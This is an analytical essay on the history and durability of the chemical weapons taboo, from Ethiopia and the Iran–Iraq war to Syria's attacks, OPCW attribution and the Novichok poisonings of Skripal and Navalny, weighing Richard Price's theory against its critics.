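# The chemical weapons taboo after its violations, from Ethiopia to Syria and Novichok, and what follows for AI

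## The chemical weapons taboo and its violations in Ethiopia and the Iran–Iraq war, 1899–1997

Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals to kill or injure. Chlorine and phosgene damage the lungs, sulphur mustard blisters the skin and airways, and nerve agents such as tabun and sarin disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles. Germany began large-scale gas warfare at Ypres in Belgium in April 1915, and its enemies soon used gas too. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war, but not its possession. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans making, holding and using chemical weapons. Nearly every state has joined it.

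Political scientists define a norm as a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, and a taboo as a norm so strong that breaking it marks the violator as an outcast, whatever the military gain. The ban on gas is a standard but difficult example of a taboo, because states keep breaking it. Italy gassed Ethiopian soldiers and towns in 1935–36, and Iraq gassed Iranians and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, argues that a taboo can survive such violations.

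### How Price explains the taboo

In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (1995) and a 1997 book, Price attributes the taboo largely to chance and power. Delegates at the 1899 Hague conference banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, a weapon no army yet had. In an interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Price calls that ban "almost a throwaway", since no one had to give anything up. The ban failed in 1915, but gas already carried a stigma when it entered war, and diplomats in the 1920s could present each new ban as the repetition of an old rule.

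Propaganda unintentionally strengthened the taboo. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that after 1918 the chemical industry and the gas warfare lobby in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and save the armies' chemical departments. This frightened the public, who wanted gas outlawed. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on first use, although a subcommittee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol. Throughout, people feared for civilians. Few civilians had experienced gas in the First World War, and Price thinks their inexperience kept the fear alive, while people grew used to the bombing of cities.

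Gas was widely expected in the Second World War, but no army used it on the battlefields of Europe. Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its camps but did not use it against Allied troops. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) acknowledges that fear of retaliation largely held Hitler back. The restraint mattered later regardless of its motive, and American senators debating Iraq's attacks in the 1980s remarked that even Hitler had not used gas. But Japan used gas in China, and *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan, 2013) examines a proposal by General George Marshall to use it against the Japanese in 1945.

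Price considers the usual explanations for the taboo "too easy". One is that gas is especially horrible, but the American Legion, which represented veterans, declared in 1926 that gas was among the most humane weapons of the war. Another is that gas is useless, but soldiers kept recommending it, as the American general Alden Waitt did for clearing Japanese cave defences. A third is deterrence, which cannot explain restraint towards enemies who had no gas to fire back. Price and Tannenwald list Korea, Algeria and Vietnam among such wars, and they also ask why leaders feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with firebombs. Algeria and Vietnam are weaker examples than they appear, because France had complete military superiority in Algeria and so little need of gas, and American forces in Vietnam did use tear gas and defoliants, which the US government said were not chemical weapons.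 Still, Price claims only that the usual explanations are incomplete, and the evidence supports that.

How would anyone tell whether the taboo was weakening? Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, where he finds no overall erosion, uses four indicators of norm robustness, meaning how well a norm keeps its hold when somebody challenges or breaks it:

- the nature of the violations
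- third-party reactions, meaning what states that are neither violator nor victim say and do
- agreement with the norm in belief and in practice
- the institutions that carry the norm out

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguish two kinds of dispute. In a dispute over application, a state accepts the norm but argues about whether it covers the case at hand. In a dispute over validity, the state denies that the norm should exist. They expect the first kind to clarify a norm and the second to weaken it. *International Norm Disputes* (2023) reports that pattern in six cases, which include torture, commercial whaling and the slave trade but not chemical weapons, provided that disputes over application do not become permanent.

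This reasoning risks being circular. If a violator's denial and the outcry against the violator both count as respect for the norm, almost any violation can be taken as evidence that the norm is strong. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann make the theory falsifiable by proposing that a norm is eroding when violations become common and other states stop describing them as violations.

### Ethiopia, 1935–36

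Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Both states were parties to the Geneva Protocol, though Ethiopia had been one for only thirteen days. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) finds no reliable report of gas until December, when an Ethiopian counter-offensive had blunted the Italian advance and cut some of its supply lines. Italian aircraft then dropped tear gas and asphyxiating gas over the Takkaze valley. Mustard followed, first in bombs and later from spray tanks. It was especially effective because most Ethiopian soldiers wore light clothing and went barefoot or in sandals. Italy used it to protect the flanks of its columns, break up troop movements and demoralise the other side. The Ethiopian government listed thirteen attacks between 22 December 1935 and 7 April 1936.

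Figures for the gas used in Ethiopia and the casualties it caused are rough. An American military intelligence bulletin of 1941, based on British War Office information, listed 4,336 mustard bombs and 540 filled with diphenylchloroarsine, an irritant meant to make soldiers pull off their masks. A Soviet estimate attributes 15,000 of 50,000 Ethiopian casualties to gas. Emperor Haile Selassie told the League of Nations that mustard had killed tens of thousands. Grip and Hart doubt that anyone will ever establish accurate numbers.

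Italy both denied the gas attacks and justified them, two defences that were hard to reconcile. Its forces sometimes made captured foreign medical staff sign statements that the accusations were false, and the Italian state did not officially acknowledge its use of gas until 1996. Italy also argued that the Protocol did not forbid gas in retaliation for war crimes, and it accused Ethiopian troops of firing dumdum bullets and attacking non-combatants. In both defences, Italy disputed how the ban applied without attacking the ban itself. Price and Tannenwald point out that it did not revive the German argument of 1915 that gas was no crueller than shellfire.

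The League imposed limited economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion in November 1935, before the December gas attacks. The sanctions excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936 without ever adding a penalty for the use of gas. In June 1936 Haile Selassie protested to the Assembly about the "deadly rain" from Italian aircraft and about the Suez Canal staying open to Italian troopships. Grip and Hart attribute the League's failure to its consensus rule and to Britain and France, which saw Italy as a possible ally against Germany.

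Gas did not become routine in the next European war, although many observers had expected it to. The norm survived in Europe partly because Europeans did not count Ethiopia as a test of it. European and American officers treated the war in Ethiopia as colonial. The US military, in a passage that *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* quotes, denied that there were lessons in the use of gas "against a totally unprepared enemy in a colonial war". German assessments were similar. Britain also treated gas in Europe differently from gas elsewhere. When reports in 1936 suggested that the two sides in the Spanish Civil War might use gas, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn of grave consequences, even if the gas was used in reprisal. But it ignored reports that Japan was gassing the Chinese.

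### The Iran–Iraq war, 1980–88

Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980 and expected to win within days. By 1982 Iran had recovered almost all its territory and was launching mass infantry assaults on Iraqi lines. Iraq turned to gas to break them up. Asadzade (2024), in *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by*, describes sporadic, experimental use in the first two years, then systematic bombardment with mustard, then deadlier agents and attacks on civilians from 1987. The Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us* dates the first use against Iranian troops to 1983. Iraq's stocks came to include mustard, tabun and sarin.

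Iraq used chemical weapons on a far larger scale than Italy had in Ethiopia. The Nation's *Iraq and Poison Gas* puts the total at 100,000 chemical munitions in the five years from October 1983. The Wilson Center cites an estimate of 100,000 Iranians exposed, nearly 30,000 of them still under follow-up care three decades later. The United Nations' *Carta de fecha 29 de julio de 1988 dirigida al Secretario General* (1988), the Spanish text of a letter from Iran's ambassador, gives Iran's own count of 242 uses between January 1981 and March 1988.

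Nobody at the UN lacked information. Iran complained in November 1983, and the Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, sent specialists to the region in 1984, 1986 and 1987 and three times in 1988. In 1985 a doctor working for the UN, Manuel Dominguez, examined Iranian patients in European hospitals, as *Medical expert reports use of chemical weapons in Iran-Iraq war* records. The Security Council's response lagged behind the findings throughout:

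| Date | What the UN's experts found | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| March 1984 | Mustard and tabun from Iraqi aerial bombs | Voiced dismay without naming a culprit |
| April 1985 | Mustard injuries in Iranian soldiers | Declared itself "appalled" and urged both parties to observe the law |
| February–March 1986 | More extensive Iraqi use than in 1984, mostly mustard | Condemned gas in Resolution 582 without naming Iraq; named Iraqi forces in a later statement, which carries less legal weight |
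| April–May 1987 | Mustard injuries in Iraqi soldiers, from a source the team could not determine | Called for a ceasefire in Resolution 598 |
| April–August 1988 | Growing Iraqi use, including against Iranian civilians | Condemned gas in Resolutions 612 and 620, again without accusing Iraq directly |

Little evidence supported the even-handed wording. Iraq showed the 1987 team artillery shells that it called captured Iranian chemical munitions, but the laboratory found no trace of mustard on them. According to the Wilson Center, Iraq's own military intelligence files record only four Iranian uses of gas before April 1987, all of them CS tear gas. Iran did make some 24 tonnes of mustard agents in 1987 and 1988. It later declared that it had never loaded them into munitions, but the discovery of Iranian mustard shells and bombs in Libya in 2011 and 2012 contradicts that claim. Iran may have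 used some mustard late in the war, but its record is still not comparable to Iraq's.

Hersh (1984), in *U.S. Aides Say Iraqis Made Use of a Nerve Gas*, reported that American intelligence officials believed they had "incontrovertible evidence" of Iraqi nerve gas use. Time's *Death by Air* notes that the United States publicly condemned Iraq's mustard attacks that same spring. But the United States wanted Iraq as a counterweight to revolutionary Iran, and it later gave Iraq imagery and maps of Iranian positions. Asadzade judges that this intelligence helped Iraq plan its gas attacks of 1988.

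In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on the Iranian town of Sardasht, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000 by Asadzade's figures. In March 1988 Iraq gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq that Iranian troops had just occupied. The usual estimate of the death toll is 5,000. This figure began as an Iranian claim, which the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported within days of the attack, and later writers have kept it as an approximation.

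American officials made it less clear who was responsible. A week after the attack, the State Department said that Iraq appeared to have used gas and that Iran might have done so too. A military paper that the US Department of Defense (1996) later released blamed Iran outright. It argued that blood agents, which are cyanide compounds, had killed the victims, and that Iran had a history of using them while Iraq did not. It also questioned the toll, because such agents are hard to concentrate over a wide area. Evidence from the ground points to Iraq. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* cites a Médecins sans Frontières team that found people apparently killed while driving, eating or fetching water, and survivors who said that planes had delivered the gas. Iraq controlled the air, as its former army chief of staff later recalled.

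For most of its war with Iran, Iraq denied using chemical weapons. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, acknowledged their use at a press conference in West Germany on 1 July 1988, seven weeks before the ceasefire took hold. In the BackStory interview, Price says that the Iraqis "refused to admit" using gas, and he reads the refusal as implicit recognition of the taboo, but his claim doesn't hold for the end of the war. Price and Tannenwald had earlier written, more accurately, that Iraq made no admission until the last year of the war.

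Aziz's admission counts against Price's argument, but what he said in making it supports the argument more strongly. He said that Iran had started it, and Iraq's leaders claimed a right of self-defence while declaring their support for the general rule against gas, so this was again a dispute over how the rule applied. But Aziz also told the reporters, "You are living on a civilized continent." That comes close to saying that the rule was for Europeans, an idea more damaging to the rule than a claim of reprisal. The response from third parties was dismal. *Silent World Fuels Growth of Chemical Arsenals*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times in August 1988, described the response to Aziz as "No reaction." Iran's ambassador warned that gas would soon join the normal inventory of conventional weapons.

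A second reason to fear imitation was that gas had worked. Iraq used nerve agents in the offensives of spring and summer 1988 that recovered its lost territory. Ayatollah Khomeini's letter explaining why Iran accepted the ceasefire cites the enemy's extensive use of chemical weapons "and our inability to neutralize them". Asadzade lists other causes, among them exhausted manpower, a failing economy and the American navy in the Gulf, but considers the attacks on civilians decisive. In the Los Angeles Times article *Iraqis’ Use of Poison Gas Stirs Fears of Proliferation*, diplomats said other states would conclude that gas was a cheap and efficient way to wage war. By Price's count, though, 25 years passed before the next large-scale chemical attack.

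### Whose deaths counted, and the road to the 1993 convention

In *A Conditional Norm* (2020), the political scientists Tezcür and Horschig argue that the norm against gas was never universal and "always remained conditional on a hierarchy of victims". Third parties, they argue, reacted weakly or not at all when powerful states regarded the victims as outside the civilised order. In *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims*, Horschig and Tezcür (2021) apply the argument to a century of cases. European governments knew that Spain was using mustard gas in Morocco in the 1920s and said nothing. The Tokyo trials punished no Japanese official for gas warfare in China. When Egypt dropped phosgene and mustard gas on Yemen in the 1960s, the US government left the criticism to its arms control agency because it was itself spraying herbicides in Vietnam.

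Price disputes little of this history. He wrote about "civilized" and "uncivilized" war in the 1990s, and in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) he says that states "more quietly tolerated" gas outside the industrialised world. He disagrees with Horschig and Tezcür about whether the pattern ended. Price believes the CWC gave the taboo a new basis, while they think the old hierarchy persisted under the treaty. They cite Amnesty International's report of chemical attacks in Darfur in 2016, which led to no international investigation, though they concede that some of its findings needed stronger evidence.

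Their cases show that protection was unequal more clearly than they show why. Britain and France wanted Italy's support against Germany, and the United States wanted Iraq to counter Iran, so strategic interest would predict much of the same silence as prejudice. The victims also had little or no gas to retaliate with. Spain in 1936 is a more telling comparison, because Britain gave a warning over a rumour of gas there but none over the actual use of gas in China. However, Spain was also far closer to Britain.

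Price describes the Chemical Weapons Convention as the international community's answer to Iraq, and the timing fits. In August 1988 one diplomat said the only good to come of the gas attacks was that a ban might now move up the agenda, and in January 1989 a conference of 149 states in Paris reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol. Several Arab governments resisted giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear ones, but they did not defend the use of gas. Iraq cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the United States had put a draft treaty before the disarmament conference in Geneva in April 1984, and the end of the Cold War removed the rivalry that had held up agreement. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and the convention took effect on 29 April 1997.

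The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) closed two gaps that violators had used. The first was the right to retaliate with gas, which many states had reserved when they joined the Geneva Protocol. Italy and Iraq had both defended their use of gas as reprisal. Parties to the CWC promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances". The second gap was in how the banned weapons were defined. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only projectiles, so the German army got round it in 1915 by releasing chlorine from cylinders.

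The CWC bans toxic chemicals by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use, such as industry, medicine, research or policing, and keeps only types and quantities that suit that use. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a shell. A new agent falls under the ban as soon as somebody makes it for war. The treaty's lists of substances guide inspections and do not limit what the ban covers. Purpose also governs riot control agents, irritants such as CS gas, which police may use but armies may not use as a method of warfare. The Trench traces this "General Purpose Criterion" to League of Nations committees and the draft disarmament treaty of 1932–34, so the idea is older than the gassing of Ethiopia. The criterion makes the ban hard to evade by inventing new chemicals, but it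 also makes compliance harder to verify, because inspectors cannot rely on a laboratory identifying the substance and have to infer its purpose from quantities, equipment and records.

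## Syria since 2012: chemical attacks, disarmament and the dispute over erosion

Syria's civil war grew out of protests in March 2011 and brought the first large-scale chemical attacks since Iraq's. In July 2012 the government of Bashar al-Assad implicitly admitted that it had chemical weapons. On 20 August a reporter asked President Barack Obama whether the weapons were secure. He replied that moving or using "a whole bunch" of them would cross a red line and change his calculations.

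*Chemical Weapons and Other Atrocities* (McCormack 2016) recounts that on 19 March 2013 the Syrian government and the rebels accused each other of gas attacks in Aleppo and Damascus. The next day, the government asked the UN to investigate. The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside the capital.

Nobody knows how many people died in the 2013 Ghouta attack. *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob 2019) gives a range from just over 300 to around 1,500, and many accounts use 1,400. The UN team put its other cases aside and confirmed within weeks that rockets carrying sarin had struck civilians. Its mandate did not let it say who had fired them. Western governments blamed Assad, while Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

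Obama called for a military strike, then decided to ask Congress first. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, told reporters in London that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up his whole stockpile within a week. Russia took up the idea, and Syria joined the CWC that month. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. The last of the declared chemicals left Syria by ship on 23 June 2014, and the OPCW announced in January 2016 that contractors had destroyed the final batch.

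### Chlorine, sarin again, and how many attacks

Reports of chlorine bombs began in 2014, before the last of Syria's declared chemicals had left the country. Chlorine suited a government under inspection because it has many lawful uses, so finding it did not prove a violation. In several attacks that the OPCW later investigated, helicopters dropped it in pressurised cylinders.

In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, President Donald Trump ordered a cruise missile strike on a Syrian airbase. The strike evidently did not deter Assad for long, since his air force dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib ten months later. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, France and Britain bombed sites linked to the chemical programme.

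The highest count of attacks is in *Nowhere to Hide*, a 2019 report by Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin. They used videos, photographs, witness testimony and other open sources to assess 498 allegations from 2012 to 2018, and judged 336 confirmed or highly likely. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (2026) counts 222. Official counts are far lower. By early 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission had confirmed 41 attacks or judged them highly likely, and a UN commission of inquiry had listed 37, of which it attributed 32 to the government and none to anyone else.

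Becker-Jakob attributes the gap mainly to differences in methods and sources. Only the OPCW tests environmental and medical samples itself, and it could not always reach the sites, so its figure is best read as a minimum. Even 41 attacks amount to a sustained practice, which matters for any claim that Ghouta strengthened the taboo.

### How the OPCW came to name perpetrators

At first, the system had no means of attribution, an official finding of who carried out an attack. The OPCW's director-general set up a fact-finding mission in 2014, but it could establish only whether someone had used chemical weapons. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW mechanism with the power to name those responsible. It found the Syrian government responsible for chlorine attacks and the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, and the Islamic State group (ISIS) responsible for using mustard gas.

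Russia rejected the findings against Syria. In November 2017, after three Russian vetoes, the mechanism's mandate ran out. Supporters of attribution then took the question to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. Britain led the effort after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal on its territory, according to *The CWC at 25*, a history of the convention. At a special session in June 2018, member states voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW identify perpetrators in Syria. The resulting Investigation and Identification Team has issued five reports:

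| Report | Attack | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force, with sarin on the first and last dates and chlorine on 25 March |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |
| February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | ISIS, with mustard |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force, with chlorine |

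The evidence is detailed. The Arms Control Association's *OPCW Investigation Confirms Syria Responsible for Three Chemical Attacks in 2017* reports that, for Ltamenah, OPCW investigators matched the sarin's chemical signature to Syrian production and used flight data to place military aircraft over the town. For Kafr Zeita, the OPCW (2026) drew on 53 witness statements and data from 13 samples. It analyzed corrosion inside the gas cylinder and the loss of zinc from its brass valve, and considered whether someone had staged the scene. This was the first investigation in which Syria cooperated, because Assad had fallen by then.

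The team can neither convict anyone nor formally find a state in breach of the convention, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds", is well below the criminal standard. It is also slow. Its five reports over nearly six years cover seven attacks, though some 33 were awaiting attribution in 2020. But its first report led the OPCW's members to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021, a penalty they had never imposed before. A small group led by Russia and Syria continued to oppose the team's mandate to attribute attacks.

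### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa opened the country to inspectors. The Associated Press (2026) reported that they found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in May 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons* lists 54 aerial bombs of the kind used at Ltamenah. Other munitions were rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Fadel Abdulghany of the Syrian Network for Human Rights writes that the teams also recovered ingredients for sarin and stocks of hexamine, a stabiliser that had already linked government forces to both attacks.

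More remnants of Syria's chemical weapons programme may turn up. *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (Sampson, 2026) reports that Syria declared 26 locations in 2013, and that the OPCW now has information on more than 100 others that may have belonged to the programme. In June 2026 the new government declared another production facility and a further chemical used to make nerve agents. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that these were the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction inspectors had verified since 2014 (*The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026) reports that in November Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile.

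So the 2013 deal did not disarm Syria. The sarin attacks of 2017 had already made this hard to deny, and the OPCW had never been able to confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. The new finds add physical evidence, including bombs, and, by the Syrian ambassador's count, more than 60,000 pages of documents. Abdulghany calls the original declaration "a deliberate fraud". Some of the bombs might date from after 2013, but building them then would have broken the convention, as hiding them did.

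A weaker claim for the deal still holds, which is that it removed far more chemical weapons than any bombing would have, as Price argued in Good Authority in 2017. The roughly 1,300 tonnes removed far exceeds anything found since. But the full extent of what Assad kept may never be known. Israel bombed suspected chemical sites after his fall, and inspectors had to leave Syria in March 2026 because of the war with Iran. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's envoy to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, does not expect a completely accurate declaration.

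In July 2026 the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Russia supported the decision, though its delegate had responded to the May discoveries by telling the OPCW's admirers to "cool their ardour". The new government evidently thinks giving up the weapons will help it regain international standing, as Price's theory would predict, but this change in attitude required the overthrow of Assad.

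### Price's argument, tested

In 2013, once the disarmament deal was in place, Price claimed that the Ghouta attack was "actually reinforcing" the taboo, since both sides denied using gas, the outcry was widespread, and Syria had joined the convention. He also saw no "stampede" of other states waiting to follow Assad's example. He thought the Bush administration had damaged the taboo on torture more than Assad had damaged the one on chemical weapons, because many governments might well copy the United States.

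In April 2017, he wrote in Good Authority that the lack of any response to the chlorine attacks was "a serious failure to reinforce the taboo" and that norms depend on punishment. But he still did not see others rushing to imitate the attacks. Nobody disputed that the norm should exist, and even ISIS denied breaking it. He found it remarkable that even Trump had used force to defend the ban. His 2019 article reached the same conclusion.

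Denial is the weakest of this evidence. Assad had a practical reason to deny using gas, because an admission would have invited American missile strikes. Iraq had much less to fear from other states in 1988, and it eventually admitted its use. Denial therefore depends heavily on the reaction a violator expects, and it adds little once other states' reactions have been counted. It also takes almost no effort. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* records that after the Saraqib finding in 2021, the official line was still that Syria "categorically denies" using them.

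Other states' reactions to the attacks are better evidence, though Price's test for them is easy to pass. He counted Obama's decision not to strike as consistent with a strong taboo, because the threat produced the deal, and he counted Trump's decision to strike as proof of one. Either reading may be right, but if both decisions support the theory, some other reaction has to count against it. Price named one, inaction over the chlorine attacks, and states largely took no action over them between 2014 and 2017.

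At least four developments would count against him:

- A government openly defends its use of gas.
- Other states stop treating such use as a violation.
- States that have the means begin to copy the violator.
- The violator carries on despite the reaction.

The first two did not happen in Syria. Even Russia attacked the investigators and their findings but did not challenge the rule. The dispute was over facts and fits neither of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's categories, because Syria accepted that the ban was valid and that it covered sarin and chlorine bombs. A dispute over facts does not clarify a norm, but it can paralyse the institutions that enforce it, as the vetoes did until the OPCW took over attribution.

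The absence of imitators is real but is weaker evidence for the taboo than Price suggests. ISIS did use mustard gas, and few states still had chemical weapons to use because the OPCW had overseen the destruction of nearly all declared stocks. One can credit the norm with that disarmament, but the lack of weapons still explains much of the restraint. Whether the taboo would restrain a state with a full arsenal remains largely untested.

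The evidence goes against Price on the last point. In 2013 he credited the reinforced taboo with the "humanitarian gains of preventing further CW attacks", but the chlorine attacks began the next year. In 2017 he suggested that Assad might have returned to sarin because Trump's secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, had signalled a week earlier that Syrians would decide Assad's future. The OPCW's team later found that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin on Ltamenah on 24 March, before Tillerson spoke. The taboo still shaped what governments said about gas and how most of them judged its use, but it did not stop the Syrian government from using it.

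### Was it the wrong norm to defend?

Other critics accept that the taboo is strong but question whether this is a good thing. The political scientist John Mueller doubted in 2013 that gas was any worse than an AK-47. Betcy Jose, who studies the protection of civilians, argued that the people of Ghouta died because someone had deliberately attacked civilians, and that the world was defending the ban on a weapon while neglecting the more basic rule against killing civilians. Charli Carpenter took up Jose's point and argued that powerful states care more about gas because it threatens them and their control of war, whereas civilian immunity mostly protects the weak.

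Price agrees with Mueller that dying from gas is not necessarily worse than dying from conventional weapons, but he defends the taboo on other grounds. He says that some 100,000 deaths from conventional weapons had moved no country to meaningful action, but the gas attack did. He also considers gas a test case for weapons that could do far more harm. Finally, he argues that anyone who says the taboo diverted attention from other killing has to show that governments would otherwise have done more about it, and he sees no evidence that they would have.

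Carpenter replied that their views were not far apart. She still worried that the outcry over gas had a "permissive effect" on other atrocities, but agreed that this needed empirical study. One Syrian research centre estimated 470,000 deaths by 2015, which shows how little the chemical taboo protected Syrians in general. But the death toll does not settle whether there was a permissive effect, because the war might have been just as deadly without the taboo.

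The difference between how gas attacks and other crimes were treated was also smaller than it looked. McCormack pointed out in 2016 that, despite all the effort to identify chemical attackers, individuals were no closer to facing trial for gas than for any other war crime in Syria. In September 2026, Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that his country was preparing its first court hearing over chemical weapons.

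Bentley (2016) also charges that political actors used the taboo to advance policies that served their own interests, and that applying it made the Syrian crisis worse. The first charge is compatible with Price's view, since a taboo that nobody respected would be useless as a tool, and he traces the ban's origins partly to power and self-interest. The second is more serious. The disarmament deal needed Assad's government to carry it out, which gave other states a reason to work with him. But to establish that the taboo worsened the war, one would have to know what Obama's strike would have done, and an attack could have escalated the fighting too.

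Brett Edwards and Mattia Cacciatori think optimism about the taboo is premature. In E-IR's *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo*, they note that supporters declared the norm intact despite the abandoned strike, the Security Council's failure to assign blame for Ghouta and the poor prospects for prosecution. Meanwhile, continued attacks had reminded governments that gas is useful for terror and control. They worry most about drugs that incapacitate people. Russian forces pumped such an agent into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and it killed at least 125 hostages.

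Edwards and Cacciatori argue that a taboo works partly by stopping people from thinking about the forbidden thing, so its defenders tend to avoid awkward borderline cases. Police use of incapacitating drugs could then spread into counter-insurgency and from there into war without any government challenging the ban. OPCW members have since dealt with part of this problem. In December 2021 they voted that spraying drugs that act on the central nervous system does not count as a permitted form of law enforcement, though Russia voted against the decision.

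## Novichok poisonings and new allegations of use, 2018–2026

On 4 March 2018, while Syria's air force was still dropping chlorine on Syrian towns, officers of Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, smeared a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's house in Salisbury, England. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family that Soviet chemists had developed in secret from the 1970s. Skripal was a former GRU officer who had spied for Britain. He and his daughter Yulia fell ill that afternoon, and a police officer, Nick Bailey, fell ill after going to the house that night. All three survived.

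### Salisbury and the reaction

At Britain's request, the OPCW sent a team to collect its own samples. In April its laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent and noted its high purity, but did not say where it came from.

Governments reacted unusually strongly. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats and the United States expelled 60. In all, more than two dozen countries and NATO expelled over 150. Russia denied involvement and expelled a similar number in return. It also asked the OPCW's executive council to back a joint Russian–British investigation. The council voted this down by 15 to 6, but 17 members abstained, a sign that many governments outside the West did not want to take sides.

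The attackers had carried the Novichok in a fake perfume bottle, which they threw away. Months later a man found the bottle and gave it to his partner, Dawn Sturgess, who put some of its contents on her skin. She died on 8 July 2018. Lord Hughes, a retired Supreme Court judge, published the findings of the public inquiry into her death in December 2025. He concluded that GRU officers carried out the attack and that President Vladimir Putin authorised it (Serjeants' Inn Chambers, *Dawn Sturgess Inquiry*, 2025).

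Hughes also considered the motive. Cooke's *Vladimir Putin ordered Skripal novichok poisonings in show of 'Russian power'* quotes him calling the attack "a public demonstration of Russian state power" and judging that the Kremlin accepted that others would attribute it to Russia. Hughes inferred this motive and presented it as the most likely explanation. If he is right, Russia's denial is little evidence of whether it respects the taboo, because a government that wants everyone to know what it did can still deny it to avoid legal consequences.

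### Adding Novichok to the treaty's lists

The CWC has three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that its members must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 has the strictest rules and covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A state may make or hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and never more than one tonne in total. In 2018 the schedules did not include Novichok agents.

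After Salisbury, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied having used Novichok agents, responded with a longer list of its own. In November 2019 the members, including Russia, adopted the first proposal and a shortened version of Russia's, both by consensus. The changes tightened controls on Novichok agents and were the first to the schedules since the treaty took effect. They came into force in June 2020.

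The CWC bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so making Novichok as a weapon had been illegal since 1997, even though the treaty's schedules did not yet name it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* is only half right to describe that omission as a loophole that Russia exploited. The gap was in verification, since no state had to report small quantities of an unlisted chemical.

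### Navalny, 2020 and 2024

Alexei Navalny, Russia's leading opposition politician, collapsed on a flight from Siberia on 20 August 2020, ten weeks after the new entries came into force. Doctors in Omsk treated him before he was flown to Berlin, where a German military laboratory identified a Novichok. The OPCW took its own samples and in October confirmed a nerve agent of that type. The agent's structure resembled those of the newly listed agents, but it was not itself listed, so the ban by purpose was still needed to cover it.

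The response to Navalny's poisoning was much weaker than the response to Salisbury in 2018. The European Union and Britain sanctioned six Russian officials and a chemical research institute. A year later, 45 states used a CWC procedure to put formal questions to Russia, which replied with questions of its own. The treaty also lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site, but none did. The Atlantic Council's *Putin cannot be allowed to use chemical weapons in Ukraine with impunity* calls the reaction to Salisbury "tepid" at best. That understates the expulsions, but the article is right that they did not prevent the attack on Navalny.

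Navalny returned to Russia in January 2021, and police arrested him at the airport. He died in an Arctic prison colony on 16 February 2024. Russia attributed his death to natural causes. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands announced that their national laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. They reasoned in the *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (Government of Sweden, 2026) that the toxin does not occur naturally in Russia, and that Russia had the means, motive and opportunity to poison Navalny while it held him prisoner.

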